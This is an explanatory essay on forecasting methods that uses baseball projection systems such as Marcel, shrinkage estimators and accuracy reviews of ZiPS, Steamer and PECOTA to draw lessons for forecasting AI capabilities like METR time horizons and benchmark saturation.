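# What Baseball Projection Systems Teach About Forecasting AI Capabilities

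## Two forecasting problems: a player's next season and AI's next year

A simple way to forecast from past results is to average the last few years or extend the recent trend. The forecaster still has to decide how much to adjust that number, using knowledge the past figures leave out or a theory of what drives them. Such adjustments can make the forecast better or worse. Baseball analysts have worked on this question in public for decades, because they publish predictions for hundreds of players each spring and have the results by autumn. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) face the same question with a much shorter record.

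*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes two forecasts that Ajeya Cotra made within two months. Cotra works at METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. In January 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured on software tasks was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra suspected that progress had sped up and forecast 24 hours, perhaps a quarter above the trend. METR then estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours, more than five times the trend. She had other grounds for the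 increase (the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest tasks at least some of the time), but she noted that the new estimate was very imprecise.

### What a baseball projection predicts

A batter's turn at the plate is called a plate appearance. Apart from rare events, it ends in a walk, which is a free passage to first base, or in an at-bat, which produces a hit or an out. Batting average is hits divided by at-bats, so a player with 30 hits in 100 at-bats has an average of .300, which is good. *In-season prediction of batting averages* (Brown, 2008) reports a mean of .255 for players other than pitchers in the first half of the 2005 season. A regular player has roughly 600 plate appearances in a season of about six months.

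A projection is a numerical forecast of a player's performance in a coming season. It may give a batting average, a count of home runs or some broader rate. Major League Baseball's glossary entry *Projection Systems* lists the usual inputs as the player's age, his past performance (with recent performance counting for more) and other factors that vary by system.

According to *The Humility of Statistical Projection*, from the baseball statistics and projections site FanGraphs, a projection estimates a player's true talent, while his actual results also include luck and the effects of his surroundings. On this view, even a good projection will miss most players by some margin every year, though fans sometimes complain that a system "missed" when a player finishes somewhat above or below his number.

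### Ability and luck

The margin of error in a batting average is easy to underestimate. Suppose a hitter has a fixed chance p of getting a hit in any at-bat. His hits over n at-bats then follow the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in n tosses of a weighted coin. The standard error of his batting average (the typical distance between the average he records and p) is √(p(1 − p)/n).

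For a hitter whose true ability is exactly .300, the standard error over 100 at-bats is √(0.3 × 0.7/100), or about .046. He will hit between .254 and .346 in about two out of three such stretches, and an average of .220 or .380 would be unusual but not extreme. Over 600 at-bats, the standard error falls to about .019 and the two-in-three range narrows to .281 to .319. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so six times as many at-bats cut it by a factor of only about 2.4. Even over a full season, a true .300 hitter has a fair chance of looking like a .280 hitter.

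How much this matters depends on how much players differ in ability. Albert (2004), in *A Batting Average*, estimated that spread from the records of all players with at least 100 at-bats in 2003. His fitted values imply that true batting averages have a mean of .268 and a standard deviation of about .020. That is only slightly larger than the spread luck produces over 600 at-bats, so ability accounts for a little over half of the variance in players' batting averages over 600 at-bats. Over 100 at-bats, it accounts for only about 17 percent.

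Other statistics depend much more on ability. About strikeouts, 90 percent of players have true rates between 9 and 28 percent of at-bats, and by the same calculation the share due to ability is nearly 70 percent after only 100 at-bats. Albert found the same pattern when he compared consecutive seasons. Between 2002 and 2003, the correlation was .83 for players' strikeout rates and .36 for their batting averages. A forecaster's choice of which statistics to forecast from therefore determines much of the forecast's quality before any modeling.

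Brown took batting records from April to June 2005 and tested several ways of predicting each player's average for the rest of the season. The obvious method, repeating the first-half average, ignores luck and did badly. Science News' *The Noisy Game of Baseball* gives the examples of John Olerud of the Boston Red Sox, who hit .405 in the first half and .257 in the second, and Henry Blanco of the Chicago Cubs, who went from .151 to .305. Brown found that predicting the overall mean, .240, for every player produced about 11 percent less squared error than repeating each player's own average, after subtracting the unavoidable error from second-half luck. The best method pulled individual averages toward those of other players, in varying amounts, and cut the error roughly in half.

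However, when Brown gave more weight to players with many at-bats, whose own averages are less noisy, the overall mean predicted worse than each player's first-half average. Much of the best method's advantage also came from including pitchers, who bat far worse than everyone else. Among the other players, the group mean removed about 62 percent of the error and no more elaborate method did significantly better, so a player's own first-half average added little to knowing his group. Brown told Science News that even a forecaster who knew every player's exact ability could beat his best method by only about 10 percent.

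### What AI forecasters predict

AI forecasts have three common targets, and they differ a good deal in how well anyone can check them.

The most familiar is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that developers and researchers use to test AI models. Like a batting average, a benchmark score is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. To estimate the score's standard error, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same binomial formula used for batting averages. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of three percentage points, so a rival that scores 92 may be no better.

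Unlike batting averages, which never approach 1.000, benchmark scores can get close to their maximum. A benchmark is saturated when scores are near its ceiling and no longer separate models. Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation by comparing the gap between the first and fifth best models with the error expected in that gap, and found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Other choices moved most benchmarks into a different category but left their ranking much the same, so "nearly half" is a rough figure, although saturation is clearly a problem.

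The 100 percent limit on test scores is a serious problem for extrapolation. The best scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from about 44 percent in 2020 to over 86 percent in 2024, according to a review from the research organization RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*). A straight line through those two points reaches 107 percent in 2026.

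Time horizons could avoid that ceiling, since tasks can always be longer, but METR needs enough long tasks to measure them. Cotra's very wide interval came from a task set that the newest model had nearly exhausted. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

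Other AI forecasts concern broad milestones, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Sarma and colleagues define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The wording of such a milestone can affect the forecast more than the evidence does. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, but for the similar-sounding full automation of labor it was 2116. Some milestones are narrower and expected sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would sooner give up all its human researchers than its AI ones. Each milestone happens at most once, so a forecaster gets one result to learn from, while a baseball analyst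 gets several hundred a year.

### Three ways to make the forecast

A baseline forecast is a simple extrapolation of past data that gives other forecasts something to beat. It gives newer observations more weight and uses shrinkage, which means moving a noisy estimate toward a group average. Tom Tango designed Marcel, baseball's standard example, to be the "minimum level of competence that you should expect from any forecaster," as quoted in Baseball Reference's *Marcel the Monkey Forecasting System*.

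AI forecasting has no baseline as settled as this, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) comes close. The paper combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score per model, finds growth of about 0.55 units a year, and extends the line for three years, which it calls a "naive extrapolation." The projected score for October 2028 corresponds to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. A full baseline would also shrink the growth rate.

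Expert judgment covers forecasts that people reach by weighing evidence without a fixed formula. It includes surveys of researchers and platforms that pool many people's predictions. Sarma and colleagues report that on one such platform, Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Experts may start from a trend, as Cotra did. Her forecast counts as judgment because she didn't use a formula to get from just under 20 hours to 24.

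A detailed model builds the forecast from several estimated causes. In AI these are typically computing power, better algorithms and research labor, sometimes with a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Such a model makes its assumptions explicit, so critics can challenge them one at a time. Modelers also have to estimate each one, and Sarma and colleagues warn that in one influential model, which ties AI timelines to the computing capacity of the brain, modest changes to a single input can move the predicted date by decades. Baseball's elaborate systems similarly combine many inputs, which may include a player's height and weight, his injuries, or the later careers of similar players.

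In *Forecasting 2003*, Tango announced a contest among a simple baseline, projection systems and readers' guesses. The baseline was a player's average over the past three years, improved by a few percent if he was young and worsened if he was old. Four designers of projection systems agreed to compete against it, and any reader could enter by looking at the players' past figures and guessing. Tango picked 32 players with unusually erratic records because he expected the systems to produce much the same forecasts for steady players. One reader objected that with so few cases any entrant might win by chance, and Tango agreed that the results would be far from conclusive. Both points apply more strongly to AI. Forecasting methods that agree in ordinary years can be tested against each other only in unusual years, which are few.

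The baseball record is evidence about forecasting methods, not about AI. The decline of hitters in their thirties has no bearing on whether AI models will keep improving, and a batter's ability stays near a league average that hardly moves from year to year, while the overall level of AI performance climbs. Baseball offers many scored comparisons of simple and complicated forecasting rules on very noisy data. AI forecasting has few such comparisons, and Sarma and colleagues list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Each lesson from baseball needs its own argument for whether it applies to AI.

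### Measuring the error

Two measures of typical error are in common use for scoring such contests. Suppose a system projects batting averages of .270, .280 and .260 for three hitters, and they finish at .280, .270 and .300. The errors are 10, 10 and 40 points, where a point is .001. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of these errors, 20 points. To get the root mean square error (RMSE), the analyst squares the errors (100, 100 and 1,600), averages the squares (600) and takes the square root, about 24.5 points.

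Now suppose a rival system misses all three hitters by 20 points. Its MAE and RMSE are both 20, so it ties on MAE but wins on RMSE, because squaring penalizes one large miss more than several small ones. The choice of measure also affects what a sensible forecaster will submit, as a reader of Tango's announcement pointed out. If a player will probably do very well but has some chance of collapsing, the median of his possible outcomes is higher than the mean, so the forecaster should enter the median under MAE and the mean under RMSE.

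## How the simplest baseball projection is calculated

Tango, whose online name is TangoTiger, named Marcel after the monkey in the television series *Friends*. He first described the method in a December 2003 post, challenging readers to find another forecasting system that anyone could explain in one line. He published the full method in March 2004 in *The 2004 Marcels* (TangoTiger, 2004). It needs only three years of batting totals and a birth year, yet according to MLB.com's *Marcel the Monkey Forecasting System (Marcel)* it typically performs on par with more complex systems. One reader objected that the method was too sophisticated for its name, since a monkey would guess at random and repeating last year's numbers would be the next step up. He added that some published forecasters probably did less than Marcel.

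### The steps for a hitter

Marcel projects each kind of event (home runs, walks, doubles and so on) separately. It multiplies the player's total from the latest season by 5, the season before by 4 and the one before that by 3, then adds the results. It does the same with his plate appearances (PA), then divides the event sum by the PA sum to get a weighted three-year rate.

The projection then adds 1,200 plate appearances (PA) of league-average batting. Tango excluded pitchers' hitting from that average and weighted each season's league figure using the player's own PA and the same 5/4/3 weights. A regular with 600 PA in each of three seasons has a weighted total of 7,200, so the league average supplies one-seventh of his projection. A newcomer with 100 PA, all of them last season, has a weighted total of only 500, so the league average supplies about 70 percent of his.

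To turn the rate into a count, Marcel forecasts playing time by adding half of last season's plate appearances, a tenth of those from the season before, and 200. (The posted formula labels both seasons a year too late, though Tango's worked example uses the right ones.) A player who bats 600 times every year is therefore projected for 560, and one who bats 300 times is projected for 380. The formula thus pulls playing time toward the middle as well, leaving a player's yearly total unchanged only if it is 500.

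The age adjustment multiplies (29 − age) by .006 for players under 29 and by .003 for players over 29, where age is the projected year minus the year of birth. A 24-year-old gains 5 × .006, or 3 percent, and a 34-year-old loses 5 × .003, or 1.5 percent. This is a crude stand-in for an aging curve, the average change in performance from one age to the next, which is hard to estimate because declining players drop out of the data. The formula as posted used (age − 29), which would have raised the projections of older hitters and lowered those of younger ones. A reader questioned the sign two days later, and Tango agreed that it should be reversed.

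Finally, Marcel rescales the results to an assumed league average, here the 2003 average. League-wide hitting can change sharply for a single season, as it did in 1987, and without this step some of that change would carry over into the projection.

Tango did not adjust for a player's speed, size or strength, or for ballparks, some of which favor hitters. He agreed that these adjustments would make the projections more reliable.

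### Carlos Beltrán's home runs

When a reader asked why Carlos Beltrán of the Kansas City Royals was projected to hit 22 home runs after averaging 26 over the three seasons, Tango replied by showing the arithmetic.

| Season | Weight | PA | Home runs | Weighted PA | Weighted home runs | League home runs per PA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3 | 680 | 24 | 2,040 | 72 | .0300 |
| 2002 | 4 | 722 | 29 | 2,888 | 116 | .0279 |
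| 2003 | 5 | 602 | 26 | 3,010 | 130 | .0285 |
| Total | | | | 7,938 | 318 | |

A league-average hitter would have hit about 228 home runs in those 7,938 weighted PA, or 34.4 per 1,200 PA. Adding those 34.4 home runs and 1,200 PA to Beltrán's own record gives 352.4 home runs in 9,138 PA, or .0386 per PA. His projected playing time is 0.5 × 602 + 0.1 × 722 + 200, or 573 PA. Multiplying that by .0386 gives a projection of 22 home runs.

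Tango stopped there because the remaining steps barely change Beltrán's projection. The age adjustment at 27 adds 1.2 percent, about a quarter of a home run. Rescaling from his weighted league rate of .0287 to the 2003 rate of .0285 subtracts roughly half of that.

Most of the gap between 26 and 22 comes from playing time. Beltrán had averaged 668 PA, and at .0386 home runs per PA he would hit 26 over that many. Shrinkage lowers his projection by less than one home run, since his own weighted rate of .0401 would produce 23 in 573 PA. Tango acknowledged that the playing-time figure depended heavily on 2003, "rightly or wrongly." A projected home run total is a forecast of playing time multiplied by a forecast of home run rate, so a miss may have little to do with the player's hitting.

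Marcel also publishes a reliability for each player, the share of the estimated rate that comes from his own record. Beltrán's is 7,938/9,138, or .87, so the league average supplies the other 13 percent. A hitter with no major-league record has a reliability of zero. Marcel projects him at the league-average rate over 200 plate appearances. Tangotiger confirms in *Marcel 2012* that this applies to players arriving from Japan, however good they were there.

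### Deriving the shrinkage formula

Adding average performance to a record is easiest to see with a team. The Hardball Times' *Elo vs. Regression to the Mean* puts the right amount for major-league teams at about 70 games. A team that starts with 15 wins and 10 losses has won 60 percent of its games. Adding 35 wins and 35 losses gives 50 wins in 95 games, or .526. If the team keeps up the same pace to 60 wins and 40 losses, the estimate rises to .559, because the 70 added games are now a smaller share of the total.

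The general formula takes a few lines. Let m be the league's average rate and t² the variance of players' true rates around it. A player records a rate x over n PA. If luck in a single PA has variance s², luck in x has variance s²/n. The forecaster's estimate is w·x + (1 − w)·m, where w is the reliability. Averaged over many players, its squared error is

w²·s²/n + (1 − w)²·t²

Relying on the player's record lets in luck, which is the part with s². Relying on the league average ignores real differences between players, which is the part with t². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives w = t²/(t² + s²/n). With c = s²/t², this becomes w = n/(n + c), and the estimate is

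(n·x + c·m)/(n + c)

This is the same calculation as for teams, with c as the number of average games or plate appearances to add. Reliability reaches one half when the sample size equals c, as The Hardball Times' *Regression with Changing Talent Levels* explains. The formula has the least error of any weighted average of x and m. *Projections* (Powers, 2024), a set of lecture notes on baseball analytics, derives it by assuming that true ability and luck are both normally distributed, in which case no other kind of rule can do better. That assumption is only roughly right. In the discussion under *Tango's 11 points to think about* (TangoTiger, 2004), one reader observed that major leaguers are the upper tail of everyone who plays baseball, so mediocre players far outnumber great ones and the distribution of ability is lopsided.

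Real records largely match the formula's predictions. The Hardball Times' *What's past is prologue* grouped hitters from 1993 to 2008 by their on-base percentage (roughly, the share of PA in which a batter reaches base) over their first 100 PA of a season. Those who started at .300 reached base at a .341 rate for the rest of the year, and those who started at .420 fell to .379. The gap between the groups shrank from 120 points to 38, which corresponds to a reliability of about .32. Individual players still varied widely around their group's average.

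### Why one constant does not suit every statistic

The baseball statistics blog Probabilaball estimated c for many statistics in *2022 and 2023 Stabilization Points* (2023), using data from the 2017 to 2022 seasons on hitters with at least 300 chances in a year. A chance is an at-bat for batting average and a PA for every other statistic. The last two columns below are calculated from the formula, with s² set to m(1 − m), the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome.

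| Statistic | League rate | c | Standard deviation of true rates | Reliability after 600 chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikeouts | .213 | 53 | .056 | .92 |
| Walks | .083 | 107 | .027 | .85 |
| Home runs | .035 | 157 | .015 | .79 |
| On-base percentage | .329 | 301 | .027 | .67 |
| Batting average | .259 | 435 | .021 | .58 |
| Doubles | .047 | 1,189 | .006 | .34 |

The value of c depends on both the variance of luck in a single PA and how much hitters differ in ability. Doubles and home runs are about equally rare, so luck in a single PA has similar variance for each, but hitters differ far more in their ability to hit home runs, so c is smaller for home runs. Hitters differ about as much in their ability to draw walks as in their ability to get on base, but luck in a single PA has almost three times the variance for on-base percentage, so c is almost three times as large.

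Marcel uses 1,200 weighted PA for every statistic. Since the three weights average 4, that equals 300 ordinary PA for a player who bats equally often each year, which is almost exactly the table's constant for on-base percentage. It is too much for strikeouts and far too little for doubles. For a regular with 1,800 PA over three years, Marcel's reliability is .86 in every category, but the table's constants imply .97 for strikeouts and .60 for doubles. Tango knew this and said he would prefer to treat each statistic separately, but that doing so would take an extra paragraph to explain. Powers suggests letting the constant and the yearly discount vary by statistic, trying a grid of values for both and keeping the pair that predicts best.

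The constants are also estimates. *Regression with Changing Talent Levels* estimates the variance of true on-base ability at .00091 for full seasons between 2000 and 2016, which implies a c of about 243 instead of 301.

### Eighteen hitters in 1970

Statisticians know shrinkage best from a small baseball data set. In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) used the batting averages of 18 players after 45 at-bats each in 1970 to predict their averages for the rest of the season. Albert (2024) recounts in *Contributions of Carl Morris in sports analytics, a memorium* that they wanted one extreme performer, so they began with Roberto Clemente, who was batting .400. They searched the *New York Times* for other players with exactly 45 at-bats because their method, which Willard James and Charles Stein had published in 1961, required every average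 to be equally noisy.

The James–Stein rule estimates reliability from the data. For k players it uses

w = 1 − (k − 3)·v/S

where v is the noise variance of each average and S is the sum of the squared gaps between the players' averages and the group mean. If the averages are spread no more widely than luck alone would spread them, w comes out near zero, and the rule predicts nearly the same figure for everyone. A wide spread brings w closer to one. For these 18 players w was .21, so each average moved 79 percent of the way toward the group mean of .265.

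Efron and Morris first rescaled the averages so that each had a noise variance of about 1. On that scale, the raw averages had a total squared prediction error of 17.56, and the shrunk averages had 5.01. Their 1977 *Scientific American* article used ordinary batting averages, and the totals were .077 and .022, the same ratio of about 3.5 to 1. The shrunk average was closer than the raw one for 15 of the 18 players. At a 1972 meeting, the statistician John Tukey had put the practical gain from such methods at no more than ten percent.

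The gain was large in good part because the samples were tiny. The rule probably shrank the averages too little. With a c of 435, the modern figure for batting average, reliability after 45 at-bats would be .09 instead of .21. Eighteen players are too few to measure the spread of ability well, and Efron and Morris had picked one of them for being extreme.

Stein's result guarantees that shrunk estimates have a lower expected sum of squared errors than the raw averages, whatever the true values are. It applies when the errors are normal with the same known variance and there are at least three quantities to estimate, or four if the rule shrinks them toward their own average. The shrunk estimate for any one player can still be worse than his raw average. Clemente's shrunk estimate was .290 and he hit .346 the rest of the season, so his raw .400 was slightly closer. Efron and Morris calculated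 that, for a single unusual player among 18, the expected squared error of the shrunk estimate could be as much as 4.6 times that of the raw average.

They also tested a compromise that limits how far any estimate can move from the player's own record. It lowered that worst case to 1.52 times and put Clemente at .351, almost exactly right. But the total error on these players rose from 5.0 to 5.8, partly because the limit also held down the estimate for Thurman Munson, who had started at .178 and went on to hit .316. A looser limit brought the total down to 4.5. With 18 players, these differences are too small to show which version is best.

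### Whose average to shrink toward

Some fans rejected shrinkage for individual players. One of them, in the discussion of Tango's 11 points, accepted it only as a statement about groups and saw no reason why other players' performances should affect an estimate of Barry Bonds. A reader signing as AED replied that mediocre players outnumber great ones, so a hitter with a .400 on-base percentage is more likely to be a slightly worse hitter who was lucky than a better one who was unlucky. Tango added that the estimate has a margin of error. In his made-up example, a .440 record gives an estimate of .430, plus or minus .030, which leaves a fair chance that the player is better than his record.

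The objector wasn't fully persuaded, and he was partly right. A forecaster who has only a batting line can't tell whether the player was lucky, so the group's experience is his best guide. But forecasters often know more. Efron and Morris knew from earlier seasons that Clemente was exceptional, and their rule didn't use that information. More years of data would have solved most of the problem. Albert Pujols had an on-base percentage of .424 over 5,900 plate appearances, and one calculation in the comments on *What's past is prologue* lowered the estimate only to .420.

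Another remedy is to shrink toward the average of a better-chosen group. AED pointed out that players with 100 to 200 at-bats hit about .240 as a group, while those with over 500 hit about .285. Shrinking a part-time player toward the league average therefore makes his projection too high, especially when he has few at-bats. Tango considered using 90 percent of the league average, which would suit rookies better and regulars worse, but guessed that the plain average would still give the smallest errors overall. Others proposed groups based on height, weight or fielding position, but the true average and spread of a smaller group are harder to estimate.

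### How quickly old seasons lose their value

In late 2016, two center fielders, Dexter Fowler and Carlos Gomez, had been worth nearly the same over the previous three years, 9.5 and 9.2 wins by a standard estimate. Fowler had just finished his best season, while the Houston Astros had released Gomez partway through that same season. Fowler signed for five years and $82.5 million, and Gomez signed for one year and $11.5 million.

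*The Math of Weighting Past Results*, by Adam Dorhauer in The Hardball Times, explains how much weight to give older results. Every season's results include luck, but an older season also reflects an ability that has since changed. Giving the older season less weight reduces the error from that change but also discards information. To find the balance, Dorhauer simulated teams whose true winning percentages had a variance of .0036 and a correlation of .9 from one season to the next. With two seasons of 162 games, the best estimate of current ability gave the older season about 62 percent of the weight of the newer one. With two single games and the same change in ability between them, the best estimate gave the older game about 90 percent of the weight of the newer one.

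For two periods of equal length, the best relative weight on the older one can be written as

r·v/(v + (1 − r²)·t²)

where r is the correlation between true abilities in the two periods, v is the noise variance of one period's result and t² is again the variance of true ability. A single game between even teams has a noise variance of .25, and a 162-game season has .25/162. Putting these into the formula gives .90 and .62, matching the simulations. If ability changes quickly, r is low and the old data lose weight. If the data are noisy, v is large and the weight rises toward r. A million observations of a player's current ability would make his past irrelevant, while one observation would leave the forecaster needing all the history available.

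Powers's lecture notes get the effect of noise backwards. They state that when noise is low, the weight on old seasons is closer to the weight on new ones, because a forecaster needs less history. A forecaster does need less history when noise is low, but that means old seasons should get less weight.

One consequence is that the right weights depend on how much a player bats. In the comments on Tango's original post, AED treated ability as drifting at random from year to year and derived a weight for a whole season of

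n/(1 + d·n·y)

where n is the number of at-bats, y is the number of years before the projected season and d is the variance of one year's drift, relative to the noise variance of a single at-bat. If d·n is 0.4 for a regular with 600 at-bats a year, his at-bats from the last three seasons should count in the ratio 5 : 3.9 : 3.2, which is very close to Marcel's 5/4/3. For a part-time player with 100 at-bats a year and the same drift, the ratio is 5 : 4.7 : 4.4. Marcel discounts his older seasons too heavily. AED thought this did little harm, because the league average already makes up much of a part-time player's projection.

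Tango chose 5/4/3 because it fitted the data on hitters best. For pitchers he used a steeper 3/2/1, which he called an educated guess.

Recency weights also affect how much to shrink. Discounting old data lowers the best value of c, but the changes in ability that make discounting necessary raise it. In Dorhauer's simulation of on-base percentage over a 162-game season, the net effect lowered c from 246 to 210. Using 246 instead of 210 made little difference. Among the hitters with the lowest projections, the average overestimate was .0036 with 246 and .0016 with 210.

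Dorhauer recommends weighting past games with a single decay rate, so that each game counts for a fixed fraction of the one after it, rather than fitting a separate weight to each game. He tested separate weights by simulating 10,000 player-seasons and using ordinary regression to predict the 162nd game from the first 161. The true weights all lay between zero and one and declined smoothly for older games, but the fitted weights varied randomly, and many fell well outside that range. Separate weights work better for whole seasons, because there are only a few to estimate and each season contains far more information than a game.

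## How accurate baseball projections have been

Other projection systems put back much of the information that Marcel leaves out, and reviewers have measured how much accuracy the extra work adds.

### What the elaborate systems add

Most systems use three or four seasons of data and, like Marcel, pull the result toward an average. PECOTA, which Nate Silver developed and the website Baseball Prospectus owns, finds past players with similar records and bases its projections on how they went on to perform. ZiPS, by Dan Szymborski, starts with weighted averages of past seasons and uses similar past players to adjust for age. According to The Hardball Times' *10 Lessons I Have Learned about Creating a Projection System*, the first version of ZiPS had only basic statistics and generic aging factors. ZiPS later replaced those aging factors with 12 sets for different types of player.

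Steamer, by Jared Cross, Dash Davidson and Peter Rosenbloom, weights and shrinks each statistic by a different amount. Tango left this refinement out of Marcel to keep it short. Oliver, by Brian Cartwright, adjusts statistics for ballpark and league so that it can use a player's minor-league record when he has no major-league one.

Newer systems add physical measurements. Derek Carty's THE BAT X uses Statcast, the major leagues' tracking data. OOPSY, which Jordan Rosenblum introduced in 2025, uses bat speed for hitters and Stuff+, a rating of pitch speed and movement, for pitchers. In FanGraphs' *Reviewing OOPSY’s Debut Season* (2025), Rosenblum describes a projection system as the product of hundreds of small decisions. That makes it hard to credit a good year to any one input.

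### Scoring the 2014 season

Reviewers usually compare systems on weighted on-base average (wOBA), which weights each batting outcome by its value in runs. A simplified version for 2014 counts a walk as .69, a hit by pitch as .72, a single as .89, a double as 1.28, a triple as 1.64 and a home run as 2.14, then divides the total by plate appearances. The average for non-pitchers that year was .315. For a hitter with typical rates of each outcome, luck alone produces a standard error of about .021 in wOBA over 600 plate appearances, and no forecast can remove that error.

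The fantasy baseball site RotoValue scored forecasts for the 279 hitters whom every system had projected. It also scored the average of all the systems, the forecasts of FanGraphs readers ("fans") and a benchmark that repeated each player's 2013 figures. A second test covered 643 hitters whom at least one system had projected. When a system had left a player out, RotoValue filled in a forecast wOBA 20 points below the league average.

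| Forecast | RMSE, 279 hitters | MAE, 279 hitters | RMSE, 643 hitters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all systems | .0303 | .0236 | .0366 |
| Steamer | .0307 | .0240 | .0364 |
| ZiPS | .0309 | .0245 | .0365 |
| Marcel | .0318 | .0247 | .0387 |
| Oliver | .0325 | .0250 | .0379 |
| Fans | .0329 | .0257 | .0384 |
| 2013 figures repeated | .0427 | .0314 | .0503 |

For the 279 hitters, Marcel's RMSE was .0109 lower than that of last year's figures, and Steamer's was another .0011 lower. By this comparison, Marcel's few steps account for about 90 percent of Steamer's improvement over last year's figures.

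But last year's figures are a weak benchmark. The actual results of the 643 hitters had a standard deviation of .0427, so predicting the group's average for everyone would have given an RMSE of about .043, much better than the .0503 from repeating 2013. Compared with predicting the average, Marcel reduced squared error by about 18 percent and Steamer by about 27 percent. Marcel still achieved about two-thirds of Steamer's reduction, but Steamer's improvement over Marcel is a much larger share of the total than it was when measured against last year's figures.

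### Where the extra information helps

Dan Meyer separately scored projections for the same season in *Evaluating The 2014 Projection Systems* (The Hardball Times, 2014), grouping hitters by how often they had batted in the major leagues. He used mean absolute error, weighted by each player's plate appearances (PA) in 2014.

| System | Up to 300 career PA (126 players) | 300 to 1,800 (217) | Over 1,800 (296) | All hitters |
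|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZiPS | .0290 | .0278 | .0269 | .0274 |
| Steamer | .0282 | .0285 | .0271 | .0277 |
| PECOTA | .0303 | .0273 | .0278 | .0279 |
| Oliver | .0293 | .0282 | .0276 | .0280 |
| Marcel | .0346 | .0296 | .0271 | .0289 |

Marcel projected veterans as accurately as Steamer and more accurately than Oliver and PECOTA. For the least experienced players, whom Meyer called rookies, its error was 23 percent larger than Steamer's. We would expect this from the shrinkage formula. Other information can improve a veteran's estimate only a little, but a newcomer's minor-league record helps a lot in judging whether he belongs above or below the league average.

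Marcel's poor rookie forecasts are partly due to a crude default. Following Marcel's own rule, Meyer gave league-average wOBA to the 152 players it didn't cover, while players missing from other systems got 20 points less. Marcel's forecasts for rookies averaged .307 and the other systems' averaged about .297, but the rookies' actual wOBA was .291. A forecaster could fix some of this error without minor-league data by choosing a lower default for newcomers. That would probably not close the whole gap, because RotoValue used the lower default for Marcel, and Marcel's deficit to Steamer still doubled, from .0011 to .0023, when the test expanded from the 279 hitters to the 643.

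The results were different the next season. Henry Druschel, writing for Beyond the Box Score, tested 2015 projections of wOBA relative to the league average for 545 hitters. The mean error was 8.8 percent of the league average for Steamer, 9.4 percent for Marcel, 10.4 percent for PECOTA and 10.6 percent for ZiPS. For 56 players who had never batted in the major leagues, Marcel's forecast of exactly average wOBA was the most accurate, narrowly ahead of ZiPS and well ahead of Steamer and PECOTA.

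Those 56 players had only 8,581 plate appearances, about 5 percent of the total, so luck may explain the result. Marcel was also the worst of the four at projecting their walks and strikeouts. Errors in the parts of a forecast can cancel out and leave the overall forecast accurate. Still, Meyer's finding on rookies rests on 126 players in one year, and Druschel's result is another reason to treat the size of the effect as uncertain.

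### Breakout seasons

All the systems underestimate players who suddenly improve. Meyer defined a breakout as a rise in wOBA of at least 30 points from 2013 to 2014. Breakout hitters averaged .341, but the five systems had projected them to average between .303 and .308. The mean absolute error ran from .0373 for Steamer to .0413 for Oliver, with Marcel at .0409. The systems did no better on players whose wOBA fell by 30 points or more. Those hitters averaged .289, while the systems had projected .312 to .316.

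Meyer suggested that PECOTA and ZiPS handled such players well because they search for similar past players. But Steamer, which does not use that method, had the smallest error on breakouts, so the evidence for his explanation is weak. The test is also harsh because it selects players after the season for having changed a lot, and many of them changed partly through luck, which nobody could have projected.

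Some large misses are bound to happen. ZiPS projects a range of outcomes for each of about 4,000 players a year, so about 800 should finish above their 90th percentile or below their 10th, as Szymborski notes in *Szymborski's 2026 Booms and Busts*. Lists of surprises are therefore weak evidence of a system's quality. One from MLB.com, *8 players who have soared past expectations in 2026* (2026), includes the pitcher Jacob Misiorowski, who had allowed 1.75 earned runs per nine innings against a ZiPS projection of 3.86.

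When a player or team starts a season far from its projection, forecasters must decide how much weight to keep giving the projection. FanGraphs' *Yes, March Projections Matter in September* tested this on teams from 2010 to 2019. It combined ZiPS's preseason projections with each player's actual playing time through August, then checked whether the result or the team's record through August better predicted September. The projections came closer for 166 teams and the records for 134. The best mix of the two gave ZiPS 62 percent of the weight.

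The ranking reversed without information about who had played. That information is unavailable in March but known by September, when the old estimates of ability are more useful than five months of new results. Szymborski (2026) argues in *Yes, Preseason Projections Still Matter* that people discard old information much faster than they should.

### Rescaling to the same league average

Before scoring the systems, most of these reviewers shift them all to the same league average. For example, OOPSY's 2025 forecasts averaged .316, weighted by how often each player actually batted, and the league hit .313, so Rosenblum subtracted .003 from every hitter's forecast. Without this adjustment, a system could rank higher or lower based on how well it predicted league-wide hitting, which depends partly on things unrelated to judging players, such as how the manufacturer makes the ball.

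Rescaling can have a large effect. If the weights stay the same, the mean squared error before rescaling equals the mean squared error after it plus the square of the average bias. The 279 hitters in RotoValue's main test had an average wOBA of .327. Fans had forecast .347, ZiPS .339 and Marcel .320. Adding those biases back raises the fans' RMSE from .0329 to about .0385, ZiPS's from .0309 to about .0330, and Marcel's from .0318 to about .0326, which would put Marcel ahead of ZiPS.

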